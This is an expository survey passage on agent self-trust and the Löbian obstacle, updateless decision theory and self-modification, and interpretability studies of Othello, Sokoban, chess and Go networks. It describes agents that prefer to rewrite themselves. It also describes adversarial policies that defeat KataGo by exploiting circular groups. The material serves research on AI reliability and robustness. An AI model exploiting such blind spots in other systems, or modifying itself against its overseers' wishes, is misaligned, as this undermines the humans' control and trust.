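The obstacle concerns proofs that A hasn't seen. If B hands A a finished proof, A can check it line by line and act on it. For any particular string of symbols *p*, T proves "if *p* is a proof of φ, then φ". Either *p* is a proof of φ, in which case T proves φ, or it isn't, in which case T proves that it isn't. But T can't in general prove the same thing about all strings at once.

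| What A has to accept | Does Löb's theorem prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A finished proof that B has handed over | no |
| A decision by B that A has simulated in full | no |
| Whatever B will later prove in a weaker system that T proves sound | no |
| Whatever B will later prove in T | yes |

The mathematician Nik Weaver pointed out how strange this is. Let C(*n*) be the claim that proof number *n* is not a proof of "0 = 1". T proves that, for every *n*, it can prove C(*n*). The argument is that if proof number *n* isn't a proof of "0 = 1", T can prove this by a direct check, and if it is, then T is inconsistent and proves everything, including C(*n*). Yet T doesn't prove that C(*n*) holds for every *n*, because that would amount to proving its own consistency. An agent that believes only what T proves therefore knows that it would accept C(*n*) for any given *n*, but it doesn't accept the general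 claim.

A person in this position would infer "C(*n*)" from "T proves C(*n*)", because she already trusts T. The agent acts as if it trusted T, but has no premise that would let it make this inference.

A designer can extend an agent's proof system T to a system T<sub>1</sub> by adding the axiom that T is sound. If T is sound, so is T<sub>1</sub>, and an agent that uses T<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor that uses T but not one that uses T<sub>1</sub>. Adding the axiom that T<sub>1</sub> is sound produces T<sub>2</sub>, but an agent that uses T<sub>2</sub> still can't approve a successor that uses T<sub>2</sub>. An agent that starts with T<sub>3</sub> can have three generations of descendants, each with a weaker proof system than its parent, and the last of them can't build a successor like itself. If the designer tries to stop this decline with an axiom that the whole system is sound,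 including that axiom, the system proves □φ → φ for every φ. By Löb's theorem it then proves every φ, including "0 = 1".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found designs that can approve successors with the same logic as their own. Abram Demski describes these designs as changing both the logic and the conditions under which the agent acts, and he thinks they all have some oddities.

### Rogers's argument that there is no obstacle

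In 2021 Morgan Rogers argued that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had drawn the wrong lesson from Löb's theorem. People reason all day without proving that their reasoning is sound, so it would be surprising if a logical agent needed drastic measures to do the same. Rogers's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The formulas of a proof system L have no meaning until something links them to the world. Rogers calls this link a *semantic map*.
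2. L is sound only relative to a map, namely when everything it proves is true on that reading.
3. L doesn't determine which map the agent uses, so no proof in L can establish that L is sound.
4. Any agent that acts on L nevertheless takes the soundness of its map for granted. Rogers calls this a *metalogical belief*, and places it outside L.
5. This belief covers every proof in L, no matter who produced it.
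6. So A can rely on B's proofs exactly as it relies on its own.

Rogers illustrates the gap between logic and the world with a chess program that has no information about castling, a special move in which the king and a rook move together. The program might deduce, without any logical error, that the enemy king is stuck in the centre, and the king might then castle. The program's logic could be far simpler than arithmetic, and Löb's theorem would have nothing to do with the mistake. Rogers concludes that the Löbian obstacle is a roundabout version of Hume's problem of induction, which is that no purely logical argument can show that our inferences about the world will be true.

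The castling example shows that an agent can have a good logic but a wrong model of its environment. In the problem as Rogers describes it, though, A and B have perfect information about their environment and complete control over it. They have no reason to doubt their model, yet A still can't prove what it needs. Rogers has found another reason why an agent can't prove its reasoning sound, but Löb's theorem would still be an obstacle even if that reason were removed.

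Demski pressed Rogers on where in the agent this metalogical belief would be. Rogers answered with the example of the chess robot, whose program doesn't explicitly include the assumption that its rules of chess are the correct ones. Rogers wrote that in practice metalogical beliefs are "entirely implicit".

### Demski's reply

Demski repeatedly asked how Rogers's agent would behave differently from the one in the 2013 paper. He noted that if the metalogical belief becomes an axiom, the result is a stronger system L′ that proves L sound but can't prove itself sound. The agent can then trust agents that use only L, but not agents that share its extra belief. Rogers had thought that adding the belief would make the logic inconsistent, but Demski pointed out that this happens only if the axiom also covers the enlarged system.

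If the belief instead stays outside the logic and doesn't change how the agent reasons, the proofs about the agent still hold. Demski compared such a belief to a talisman that the agent keeps in its back pocket.

To describe the chess robot, he proposed distinguishing *aliefs* from *beliefs*. A logical agent's aliefs are the axioms and theorems that inform its actions, and its beliefs are the ones it explicitly endorses. He likened this to the difference between knowing how to ride a bicycle and being able to explain how cycling works. In these terms, the robot alieves the rules of chess but has no beliefs about them.

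"Alief" covers both the rules of chess, which are in the robot's program and determine its moves, and the claim that these are the rules of the game in front of it. The robot executes the rules but merely relies on the claim. Rogers at first denied that the robot uses such assumptions in choosing its moves. Demski objected that a robot would be no good at chess if the rules had no bearing on what it did. Rogers agreed that the denial was a mistake, and that the robot gets good at whatever game it implicitly takes chess to be.

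With this vocabulary, Demski's case runs as follows:

1. An agent built on L acts on what L proves, so it alieves L.
2. L can prove weaker systems sound but not itself, so the agent doesn't believe L.
3. To trust another agent is to be willing to rely on it for critical tasks.
4. A simple logical agent is willing to do this only if it believes what the other agent alieves.
5. So it can't trust an agent that reasons as it does, and this includes its own future self.

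Rogers brought up the rogue detective of television dramas, whose superiors reject his methods and so don't expect his deductions to be right. Demski thought this example supported his own side, because the superiors would often have reached the same conclusion in the detective's place. They can't accept it from him because relying on someone else's use of a piece of reasoning has different requirements from using it oneself.

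Rogers used "belief" to mean whatever the agent can prove in L, and "alief" to mean this plus the assumptions that connect L to the world. Demski at first thought this reversed his own definitions. Much later, without rereading the whole exchange, he wrote that he seemed to have invented the disagreement. For both of them, an agent alieves more than it believes.

### Where the two sides part

Rogers accepts Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper, but disputes the fourth premise of Demski's argument. Rogers thinks that A need only alieve what B believes, provided that it is sound. A would act on any proof in L, so a proof in L from B should be good enough too. Rogers adds that a definition of trust is clearly bad if it implies that an agent fails to trust itself. Demski replies that the failure is a problem with simple logical agents, not with the definition of trust. He wants an agent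 that can actually decide to delegate.

Both are reasonable meanings of "trust", but they apply to different situations. If B finds a proof, sends it to A and waits for permission, A can check the proof and go ahead, which Löb's theorem never prevented. If B will be out of contact, A has to decide in advance whether to build an agent that will act on its own proofs. Rogers notes that B acts only on proofs in L, so anyone who trusts its proofs can also trust its actions. But A's rule requires a proof that building B achieves G, and A's readiness to accept B's proofs when they arrive isn't such a proof. Under this rule, A doesn't build B, whatever A takes for granted.

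They also disagree about whether a decision depends on the link from symbols to the world. Rogers holds that metalogical beliefs matter only when an agent applies its completed reasoning to its surroundings. That seems right for the ordinary case. When A has a proof about carrying the parcel upstairs, it acts on the proof without using "whatever T proves is true" as a premise. If it needed that premise, it would face the same regress as Achilles with his notebook. But when A considers building B, it needs the soundness of T in the middle of a proof, to get from "T proves that *b* achieves G" to "*b* achieves G". A habit of acting on proofs doesn't help at that point, because A is still trying to predict what an agent with that habit will achieve.

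So Demski has the better of the argument about the agent in the 2013 paper. Rogers's idea could still be the start of a different agent. A programmer could give A a second rule:

*Also build any agent that T proves to have goal G and to follow the first rule.*

A can now build B. A executes the second rule without having proved that the rule is good, just as it already executed the first. B has only the first rule, so it can't build a successor. For agents to keep building successors, the programmer has to widen the second rule to cover agents with both rules.

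The widened rule allows the agents to keep delegating forever. A can build B, B can build C, and so on, all following the rules while the parcel stays in the mailroom. This might not matter for a goal such as "never spill the acid", since robots that only build other robots don't spill acid. For a delivery, the programmer would need to limit how often an agent may pass the task on. Someone also has to establish that the rules are good. A can't do this by proof in T, but the programmer can by assuming that T is sound. An agent can therefore delegate without endorsing its own reasoning if its designer has endorsed that reasoning.

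Rogers suggested something similar, in which both agents may have the stronger system L′ but accept only proofs in L. Demski thought this amounted to lobotomizing the successor. If A is under the same restriction, the original problem remains, because L can't prove that delegating is safe. Demski also considered a more radical reading, on which an agent should use formal logic only as a tool, and another system, such as one trained by reinforcement learning, should decide when to use it. He called this a legitimate response, but it gives up on using logic to describe how the agent makes decisions, which was the purpose of the exercise.

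Rogers also proposed in the original argument that an agent should start out less than certain that its reasoning is sound and test this against experience. When the reasoning fails, the agent should change its logic or its map, or learn in which situations the logic works. This is sensible, but the chess robot can't do it because its assumption is entirely implicit. When the enemy king castles, the robot has no claim about its rules that it could become less confident in. To test its metalogical belief, it would have to represent that belief somewhere, as the checking program does when it lowers its confidence that its rulebook describes the current game. The part of the robot that represented the belief would then have background assumptions of its own.

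Years after the exchange, Demski wrote that he had been stubborn to insist on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and that the 2013 paper had claimed only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one. He also wrote that he still hadn't understood Rogers's approach. His concession doesn't make the two situations alike, because an agent that can check every proof before anything happens doesn't need to trust the reasoning behind it.

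### Trust as a lack of any wish to interfere

By 2025, Demski and colleagues were using a definition of trust that doesn't mention proof. A *trustor* trusts a *trustee* if, given the opportunity to modify the trustee, it would not prefer to do so. Each is an agent at a moment of decision, so the two may be the same agent at different times. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications. A person can be the trustor, deciding whether to leave an AI system as it is, or the trustee, when a system is content to let people decide whether to shut it down.

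This definition suits agents that weigh probabilities. Such an agent chooses the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It only has to expect that tampering with its successor would bring no improvement, not prove that the successor will succeed. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any such agent would trust itself. Demski and colleagues set out to show this, and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

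Trust in the new sense can be much weaker than endorsement. An agent that expected nothing from its successor, or from any modified version of it, would also have no wish to interfere.

Their agents follow *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would be in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, and under the better-known decision theories it should refuse. But an agent that pays averages (100 − 10)/2 = $45 per toss, and one that refuses gets nothing. An agent that expected to refuse would therefore want to modify itself beforehand into one that pays. A UDT agent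 pays without being modified, so it has no such reason to change itself.

In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy π at once, and picks the one with the highest expected utility,

π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E(*u* | my policy is π)

where *u* is utility and "argmax" stands for whichever option makes the expression largest. To show that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume *policy fairness*: how well a policy does depends only on the outward behavior it leads to. They then compare any self-modifying policy with one that looks the same from outside. If a robot would solder its own circuits in order to turn left tomorrow, another robot could pretend to solder and then turn left by choice. Under policy fairness the two policies have the same expected utility, so the soldering gains nothing.

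Policy fairness rules out a world that rewards agents for how they work internally, such as one where a rich eccentric pays robots for having had their circuits altered. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying the same. The proof is still disappointing, as Demski and colleagues admit. The agent settles everything in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made, which violates the Vingean principle.

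### What takes the place of soundness

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, is more realistic, because it decides what to do about each observation separately and is uncertain about its other decisions. But this can lead it to choose badly. Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability *r* to its other choice being red, pressing red is worth $5*r* on average and pressing green is worth $10(1 − *r*). Red looks better whenever *r* is above 2/3. An agent that expects itself to press red will therefore press red, so it would gain by rewiring itself to press green.

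Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assumption. *Policy coordination* requires that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged one at a time, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. With this and policy fairness, they prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They acknowledge that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. This is close to assuming soundness, but for good decisions instead of true theorems.

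They then replace this assumption with more specific ones. Each self-modification may change only one of the agent's responses and must not trigger further modifications. Forcing a response by self-modification must be worth exactly as much as giving that response anyway. The most important assumption is *faith in joint argmax*. Roughly, the agent must expect to do at least as well by taking whichever action its calculation will rank highest as by taking any particular action it could name now.

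This can fail for an agent that doesn't know what its own calculation will produce. Suppose a robot will have to choose tomorrow between the lift, which it values at 8, and the stairs, which it values at 6. It thinks there is a 50% chance that tomorrow's calculation will mistakenly select the stairs. It therefore values "whichever my calculation ranks highest" at only 7, and would rather hard-code the lift today. An agent that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would know that the calculation selects the lift, and would value following the calculation at 8 too. Real agents lack that knowledge, so for them the assumption is a kind of faith. Like A's missing premise, it concerns the output of a process that the agent hasn't yet run.

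A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows this faith to be slightly misplaced. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, it values no self-modifying action at more than ε above the best ordinary action. Other errors, such as misjudging which action its decision procedure will select, add to this one. If the errors are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent's preference for modifying itself can't exceed 0.6.

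The follow-up then considers an agent that faces its decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards what each combination of choices is worth. Under suitable conditions, its average preference for self-modification shrinks towards zero. The proof also suggests that the agent need not endorse its estimates. It picks the action with the highest estimate and never needs to estimate how good its estimates are, so there is no regress of beliefs about beliefs.

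One of the conditions is that the agent's choice in one situation is no evidence about its choice in another. Without it, even a clearly better option can look worse. The follow-up gives an example in which the value of options X and Y depends on whether the agent chooses P or Q elsewhere:

| | If it chooses P elsewhere | If it chooses Q elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

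X is better in both columns. But if the agent thinks that choosing X is correlated with choosing Q elsewhere, and choosing Y with choosing P, it will value X at 0.2 and Y at 0.8. The condition rules this out, but it is an awkward assumption to make about a single program, whose decisions in similar situations may well be correlated. The follow-up suggests two ways to avoid this assumption. One accepts a less than optimal result and substitutes a condition the agent can check itself. The other requires the agent to explore its environment.

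An average that shrinks to zero also permits endless lapses, so long as they become rarer. An agent that wrongly wanted to rewrite itself in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have 100 lapses in its first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% and continue toward zero, so it would satisfy the theorem. That is excellent performance for a robot choosing between the lift and the stairs. But if an agent really can rewrite itself, the theorem may stop applying after a single lapse, because the agent that faces the next round might no longer be the one the theorem describes.

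## What trained game-playing networks represent

For each agent discussed so far, a programmer or mathematician decided which rules to state and which to build in, but nobody makes this decision for a neural network. Training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, and researchers then have to find out by experiment what the network represents. They often use board games for this because everyone agrees on the rules.

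### Reading a board from a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Its training data contained only the names of squares, such as "D6", and did not state that the squares form a board, that discs have colours or that some moves are illegal.

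One copy of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from championship games. The first copy's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, and the second's 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every training game that began with it, and trained a network on the rest. That network still predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

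Othello-GPT therefore conforms to the rules very well, but it might do so without keeping track of the board. As it processes a list of moves, each of its eight layers produces 512 numbers per move, called *activations*. Researchers train a probe to predict from these numbers whether each square is empty, black or white, then test it on positions it wasn't trained on. If the probe does well on those, the activations carry information about the board.

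A powerful probe might itself calculate the board from the traces that a list of moves leaves in any network. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained the same probes on a network with random weights. They used *linear* probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, and *nonlinear* probes, which have a small extra layer and can compute more. The error rates below are for the best layer of each network.

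| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe had the same capacity in all three cases, so the fall from 25.4% to 1.7% must be due to what the network learned.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) showed that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly, encoding each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Li and colleagues had concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear because linear probes for black and white discs did so badly. The activations that stand for a black disc at one step stand for a white disc at the next, so no fixed weighted sum can pick out the black ones. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*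 (2025) reports that linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" are more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer onwards. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels don't match the way the network encodes the information.

The result also extends beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board, with very similar features.

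### Changing the board

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. The position of the sunlight on an office floor carries information about the time, but the staff may go to lunch by the clock. An experimenter could test this by setting the clock forward an hour and watching when they leave. For the same reason, intervening on a network's activations gives stronger evidence of what information the network uses than reading the activations does.

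Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They then let the network finish its calculation. If the network uses the represented board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the list of moves it received hasn't changed. The researchers took the network's top *N* predictions, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

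Without the intervention, the network still predicted moves for the original board, so its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors. The intervention reduced that average to 0.12. In another thousand cases, no sequence of legal moves could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never encountered a game that led to such a board, so it can't have memorised the right moves.

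The researchers had to repeat the change in successive layers until it was no longer reversed, because later layers also draw on what earlier layers stored about the previous moves. In one example, after a change in only one layer, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour.

These experiments test whether one internal state underlies many different reactions, much as Evans and Davies looked for patterns of loss and revision in speakers. Othello-GPT's internal board meets several of the conditions for explicit representation, since it exists while the network runs, later layers use it to choose moves, and each new move updates it. It is less clear whether the board can serve as a premise for anything besides predicting moves.

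### The board and the rules

A system can represent the board without representing the rules it relies on. The chess program in Dennett's story also stored the current position, but it executed its instructions without representing them.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that found part of the mechanism for trapping discs. A neuron in an early layer fires after a trapping move and changes the network's representation of the board so that the trapped discs switch owner. The neuron carries out part of the rule, but nothing about it suggests that the network could use the rule as a premise, for instance to work out how the game would go if only diagonal lines counted.

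Cao and colleagues looked for signs of the rules themselves. They sorted illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the kinds of violation. They also tried a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activations change from one step to the next, and compares the steps just before a move with those just after it.

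Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this detector scores the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does best on moves that trap nothing (76%) and only slightly better than chance on moves onto occupied squares (60%). Applying it to a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the activations as combinations of a few features at a time, raised the overall figure to about 75%.

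So an illegal move produces a detectable signal in the network, which an engineer could use as a warning. Cao and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether this signal affects the network's own predictions. Even if it does, the signal would represent only that this move is illegal, which is the result of applying a rule to one case. The checking program for noughts and crosses also held the rulebook itself as a claim, and could lower its confidence in that claim. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT has a state with this role.

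### Plans that nobody programmed

A network might also learn to plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and good play seems to require thinking ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent called DRC. The agent is *model-free*: its designers gave it neither a model for predicting the effects of its actions nor a planning algorithm, and it learned from rewards alone. The researchers trained probes on the agent's activations to detect concepts that would be useful for planning. They traced how plans formed inside the agent, then altered those plans to check that its behavior changed too.

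The probes found plans, and the interventions showed that the plans affect what the agent does. The plans appeared during training when the agent became able to benefit from extra time to compute before acting, as one would expect if it uses that time to plan. Bush and colleagues compare the agent's planning method to a parallel *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal until the two meet.

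"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" presents its results as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. Programmers wrote the STRIPS robot's planner, but DRC, the agent studied in the paper, learned something that works like one. DRC's activations represent its plans, but the evidence doesn't show that DRC represents the method that produces them.

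Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network without the search. It used tactical puzzles that have a single best line of play and are hard to solve without considering future moves. Suppose the solution is a knight move now and a rook capture on h7 two turns later. If the network picks the knight move because it has anticipated the capture, its activations for h7 should affect that choice.

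To test this, Jenner and colleagues used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations in one position with those from another and measures how the output changes. Patching the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. However, they could not describe the algorithm precisely and had tested only a single line of play. The network might follow one promising line without comparing it with others.

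Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. The look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network seems to "forget", and investigates whether the look-ahead fails on them or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors (general habits about which moves tend to be good) override the look-ahead.

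### A theorem about general agents

These experiments show that some networks learn to represent their world, but not that a capable agent must do so. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior needs no internal one. Pengi's designers had taken a similar approach.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that agents with a certain kind of generality can't do without the information in a world model. Their theorem assumes an environment with

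- finitely many states, which the agent observes fully,
- at least two actions,
- fixed probabilities for what each action does in each state, and
- a way to get from any state to any other.

The agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)*P*, where *P* is the best possible agent's probability of success and δ is this agent's maximum failure rate.

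The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a delivery robot has to deal with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An engineer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice between two goals:

- turn left, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open at most *r* times; or
- turn right, then do the same and have it open more than *r* times.

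The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier outcome. Its first turn shows which outcome it picked.

| *r* | Door opens at most *r* times | Door opens more than *r* times | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The engineer raises *r* step by step and sees the robot switch from right to left at 7. An optimal robot switches there only if the door opens on about 65% to 74% of pushes. More pushes narrow the range. The engineer can repeat this for every state, action and result to build a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

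A robot that is less than optimal may switch too early or too late. If *p* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push counts as two steps and the first turn as one, so a goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201. If the robot always achieves at least 80% of the best possible success rate, then δ = 0.2, and the error for the sticky door is at most √(0.42/160), or about 0.05. Making the goals four times as deep would roughly halve this bound.

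The bound is weaker for rare events. If the door has a 1% chance of jamming, the same robot could be wrong by up to 1.1 percentage points, so it might treat jamming as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited abilities need not learn about transitions that seldom happen.

The paper also reports tests of the procedure on agents that broke its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

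Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to environments that the agent observes only in part, and to agents that choose at random. For the theorem to apply to a randomising agent, its failure rate must be below 1/2. In the sticky door example, a robot that tossed a coin between left and right would succeed half the time without any information about the door, which is always at least half the best possible rate.

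### Why short-sighted agents escape

Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract these probabilities from an agent whose goals concern only the very next state. Suppose a robot wants the door open at the next step and presses a green button instead of a red one. Pressing green is a good choice if green opens the door 90% of the time and red 30%, but it is also a good choice if both open it 90% of the time, or if both open it 1% of the time. Any choice the robot makes is compatible with every possible probability.

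The goals in the proof avoid this by making the agent compare how often the door opens with a fixed number, instead of comparing one button with another. Counting successes requires repeated attempts, so the agent must be able to pursue goals with several steps.

The theorem may also not apply to an agent with a single goal. A chess program that only tries to win can't be asked to lose exactly three pawns first, so the engineer can't present it with the necessary choices. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict Pengi, which played one game, but it counts against the hope that an agent could handle many long tasks Pengi's way, without learning how its world works.

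### What the theorem doesn't give the agent

Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes the world model. They note that the proof doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

An agent could consist of an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. The theorem applies to this agent, so an engineer could work out the door's probability by consulting enough entries. But no entry contains the number 0.7, and the agent looks up only one entry at a time. The table contains the probability in the same way that a complete list of chess positions and their legal moves contains the rule for bishops.

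Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no table of this kind could fit in a real machine. A trained network needs a more compact way of choosing, which might well include states that represent how likely the door is to open. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof, and only probes and interventions could confirm that a particular network has such states.

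An agent could in principle use the engineer's procedure on itself, by asking what it would do if it had each of these goals. It could then use the probability as a premise in its reasoning. The theorem doesn't imply that any agent does this, and considering a hundred imaginary goals before every step would make an agent slow.

The extracted model also omits assumptions that the agent relies on. The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change, but the model lists only the probabilities. If someone oils the door, the model will be wrong, and it contains no claim such as "this door still works as it used to" for the agent to doubt.

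### When a network has to learn something new

An agent with a good world model should be able to use it for new tasks. A person who understands how Othello works can quickly learn to report which side has more discs on the edge of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a network on a small set of examples of a new task and looking at how it extrapolates to other cases. The way a network tends to extrapolate is its *inductive bias*.

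Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on a few labelled games. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If the network extrapolates from the board, it should give games that reach the same board the same label, and usually treat different boards differently. They scored both tendencies on a scale from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1, for a perfect one.

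A transformer, the kind of network Li and colleagues used, scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike after it had learned to predict Othello moves, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Scores for telling boards apart were worse after training in all five types of network tested, even though the trained networks' top predictions were legal at least about 90% of the time.

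The networks tended to confuse different boards that have the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves, which was its original task.

This result is compatible with the probes that read the board almost perfectly, because the two methods measure different things. Probes and interventions show what information a network has when it predicts a move, while the tests of inductive bias show what it relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. A network could represent the board and still fail these tests because the training method didn't make use of that representation. Failing is still informative, because Evans separated beliefs from dispositions by the number of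 projects they serve, and by that measure Othello-GPT's board looks more like part of the mechanism for predicting moves than like a belief about where the discs are.

Vafa and colleagues' other main example is about planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to

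*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers used software to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), so it didn't depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time.

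Distance was missing from three of the five formulas, even though the positions the network was given show how far each planet is from its sun. The test is arguably less fair for mass, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network had little chance to learn it from positions alone. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning a law of gravity, much as Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses before Newton explained them.

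### Circular groups in Go

The networks in these tests made mistakes when researchers gave them a new task. Programs that play Go, the board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, have also lost at the task they trained for.

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its programmers gave it the rules and a search algorithm, and it learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

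The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 *visits* per move, the program's unit of search. It could still win when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Extra search helps only if the program eventually evaluates the resulting positions correctly, and KataGo misevaluated these positions. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs with it.

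KataGo relies on a method of judging whether stones are safe that works only if its opponents don't build certain circular shapes. No part of the program states that condition, and its programmers didn't know about it. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method that fails for large rings because its convolutional design processes small neighbourhoods of the board.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and two possible remedies. The first remedy was to add circular positions to the training games, which KataGo's developer had already done. For the second, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. To test the explanation, they trained a new program with a *vision transformer*, which isn't limited to small neighbourhoods. They then played each defended program against an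 attacker that had trained against it.

| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on circular positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences forced attackers to use more computation, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already met. But as of mid-2024, none of the defences withstood a new attacker, and nearly all of the reliable attacks still used circular groups. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that judge positions as it does.

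The new attacks differ from the old ones in, for example, the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor and can easily explain to a novice how to defend against all the attacks. The defended networks had to learn to counter each variant more or less separately. By Davies's test of revision, this is evidence that they have no single state for "circular group" whose correction would repair their judgement of every variant.

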